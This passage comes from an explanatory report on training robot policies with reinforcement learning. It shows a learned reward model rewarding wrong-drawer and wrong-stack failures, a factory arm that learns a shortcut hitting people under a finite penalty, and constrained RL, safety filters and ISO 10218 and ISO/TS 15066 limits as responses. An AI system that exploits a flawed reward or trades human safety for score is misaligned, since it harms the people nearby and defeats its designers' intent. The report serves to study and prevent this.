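| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Exact task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

This is because most of the starting policy's failures achieved very little and scored low. On average, successful attempts scored 0.64, attempts that opened the wrong drawer 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored much higher than a typical attempt, though slightly lower than success.

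A formula makes this more precise. When training also penalises the policy for departing from its starting behaviour, the best new probability of an attempt x is

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the attempt's score and β sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose every attempt gets the average score for its kind, which works out at about 0.18 for the other failures, and β is 0.5. Successes then rise from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts and wrong drawers from 14 to 23 per cent, while other failures fall from 69 to 47 per cent. I.e. both kinds of high-scoring attempt grow at the expense of the rest.

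This suggests checking the starting policy before training by having someone label its attempts and comparing the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. In all nine of the team's studies, the check correctly predicted whether training would make such failures more common, and the team made seven of the predictions in advance. One concerned an arm that had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in the arrangement where the check had predicted an increase, and eliminated them in the two where it had not.

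The correction in the last row of the table removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position and re-renders the images, and Robometer scores the new images. This correction requires a simulator, so a team training directly on hardware would need a different one. The team could still run the check by hand, since labelling 120 to 512 videos is feasible.

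Error counts from one set of tasks may not carry over to another. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced the model, reports 18 correct detections of success and no false ones during training on its own tasks. In the drawer task, *CriticHack* found that the same kind of detector accepted 89 per cent of wrong drawers but only 73 per cent of successes. Reward models can also give contradictory rewards for the same movement when someone paraphrases the instruction, as *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes.

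### From simulation to the robot

Training on hardware avoids the sim-to-real gap, but the operator's time limits how much the robot can practise. As an example of the gap, the drawer policies trained on exact task completion succeeded in 31 per cent of simulated attempts but only 20 per cent of physical ones.

One remedy is to randomise the simulation by varying friction, weight, delays and lighting from one attempt to the next, so that the policy can't rely on any single value. If a real crate needs a push of 30 newtons and the simulator assumes 25, a policy trained only at 25 may fail. Training it on values from 20 to 40 should let it cope, though it may push harder than necessary. Randomising doesn't help with effects that the engineers didn't think to vary.

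Adaptation reduces the need for a compromise. The policy estimates the current conditions from the last few seconds of movement and adjusts to them. For example, the policy pushes harder if the crate moves less than expected. It can adapt only to differences that show up in its sensor readings, and it may make mistakes before it has enough readings.

Engineers can also fine-tune the policy on the physical robot, as Lee and colleagues did with a policy that had first learned from recordings. This trains the policy under real conditions, but engineers then have to measure the reward on the robot, which raises all the problems described above. For robots among pedestrians, fine-tuning would also mean practising on people, because adjusting friction or weight settings cannot correct a poor model of how people react.

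### Why a mixed team multiplies the work

Each type of robot needs its own version of this work. In the simulated search team of Calzolari and colleagues, the drone-like robots have mass and air drag, while the ground robot has a heading and a turning speed. Any of these values could be wrong for a real robot, and an error that is harmless for one type may matter for another. For example, if messages arrive half a second late, a drone flying at 5 metres per second is 2.5 metres from its reported position, while a ground robot moving at 0.5 metres per second is 0.25 metres away.

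Testing the robots one at a time doesn't cover the combinations of conditions a team can face. With three robots and four conditions for each (normal, slow motors, late messages and noisy sensors), there are 12 individual tests but 64 combinations. Training time on hardware also multiplies. If three types of robot each had to learn ten tasks at HIL-SERL's average of two hours per policy, an operator would have to supervise 60 hours of training before the robots practiced as a team.

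A fault in one robot also changes what the others should do. If dust halves the range of a drone's sensor, for example, the ground robot should search more of the area itself instead of waiting for the drone's reports. Engineers can include such faults in the randomised simulation, but the robots then also have to learn to recognise a partner's faults.

Physical experiments have covered little of this. CRAFT's two four-legged robots and Seraj and colleagues' scouting and firefighting robots ran together on hardware, but both teams had learned only in simulation. HIL-SERL trained two physical arms together, but with a single policy and a single reward. Controlling both arms this way avoids having to determine which one earned the reward, but it is harder with a drone and a vehicle that may lose contact with each other.

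### Penalties, limits and filters

A large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh any finite penalty for harm. The crash penalties in driving rewards had this weakness, and finite penalties in a factory have it too.

Suppose an arm packs 360 parts an hour on a route that avoids a shared workbench. Cutting across the bench would raise this to 450, but the arm would hit someone about once an hour. If each part earns 1 point and each contact subtracts 50, the shortcut gains 90 points an hour and loses 50, so the arm learns to take it. With a penalty of 100, it learns to stay away. If the company later doubles the reward for each part without changing the penalty, the shortcut gains 180 points an hour and loses 100, so it is worth taking again.

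*Constrained reinforcement learning* separates the harm from the reward. The policy maximises

E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

where r_t is the reward, c_t is the harm at each step and d is the most harm allowed. As in Amazon's tote system, training can charge λc_t for the harm and adjust the weight λ until the policy keeps within the limit. Doubling the value of a part doesn't help the shortcut, because λ then rises as well.

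However, if the limit is an average of 0.1 contacts an hour, the arm's best policy is to take the shortcut a tenth of the time, which packs 369 parts an hour and reaches the limit. The learner also has to estimate the contact rate, and it may have to cause some contacts to do so.

A *safety filter* checks each action just before the robot carries it out, and changes or blocks the action if it looks unsafe. If someone is at the bench 5 per cent of the time and the filter stops the arm whenever they are there, the arm can take the shortcut the other 95 per cent of the time.

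| Method | Parts packed per hour | Contacts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 50 | 450 | 1 |
| Penalty of 100 | 360 | 0 |
| Average limit of 0.1 contacts | 369 | 0.1 |
| Safety filter | About 428 | 0, if it detects people and stops in time |

With the filter, the arm packs about 22 fewer parts an hour than with the unrestricted shortcut. A stricter filter could reduce output much more. If it also stopped the arm for people who were only walking past, and they were there 25 per cent of the time, the arm would pack about 338 parts an hour, fewer than on the longer route.

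Calzolari and colleagues' filter scales the proposed action by the largest factor among 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.25, 0.1 and 0 that keeps the robot clear of everywhere its neighbours could reach during the next step. The calculation depends on the robot's body, because the filter represents the area a drone could reach as a square and the area a ground robot could reach as a disc. It enlarges both areas to allow for the robots' size and a safety margin.

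The ground robot's action is a speed, so a factor of 0 makes it stop, but the drones' action is a force, so a factor of 0 lets them coast. A drone already heading quickly towards a neighbour may therefore have no safe option, and scaling down a braking force would make a collision more likely. A filter for a real drone should be able to brake and should look far enough ahead to brake in time. The filter used here also checks only for collisions with other robots, not with people.

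A penalty is still useful when a filter enforces the limit. If the filter corrects every dangerous action without a penalty, training does little to discourage the policy from proposing such actions, and the robot will keep slowing down or stopping unnecessarily. Penalizing collisions or interventions by the filter encourages smoother behaviour.

HIL-SERL also enforced a limit in the low-level controller, beneath the learned policy. For tasks that involved contact, it used spring-like impedance control and restricted how far the target position could be from the arm's current position. If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the target can be at most 1 centimetre away, the spring force is at most 10 newtons, regardless of the policy's output.

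### What the safety standards require

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including the robot's tool and the space around the robot. The 2025 edition incorporated the guidance from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, on sharing a workspace with people. Other rules cover automated cars and hospital delivery robots.

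The standard requires a risk assessment of each installation. It also requires protective functions, such as emergency stops and monitored limits on speed or force, to meet set levels of reliability. A policy's average return is no evidence of that reliability, however large the contact penalty was during training. Changing the gripper or moving a workbench can create new hazards, even if the policy and its reward stay the same.

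One way to share a workspace is to keep the robot far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it. The minimum distance is roughly

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s the robot's stopping time and B its braking distance. C allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensors detect them, and Z for errors in the measured positions. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it has to assume 1.6 metres per second.

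Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 seconds. If we leave out C and Z, it must stay 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres away. A heavier robot that needs a full second to stop must stay about 2.4 metres away. Each type of robot in a mixed team therefore needs its own distance, and poorer sensors increase that distance.

The other way is to allow contact but limit its force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for different parts of the body, chosen with the onset of pain in mind. For sustained contact, such as trapping a hand against a table, the limit is 140 newtons for hands and fingers and 65 newtons for the face. The specification allows twice the sustained limit for a brief impact on the hand, but it doesn't allow this for the face. Pressure limits also apply, so a sharp tool can be unacceptable at a force that would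 be acceptable for a padded one.

These limits apply to each contact, whereas a reward sums over all of them. If a robot arm touches someone's hand nine times at 20 newtons and once at 300, the average is 48 newtons, but the 300-newton contact breaks the limit.
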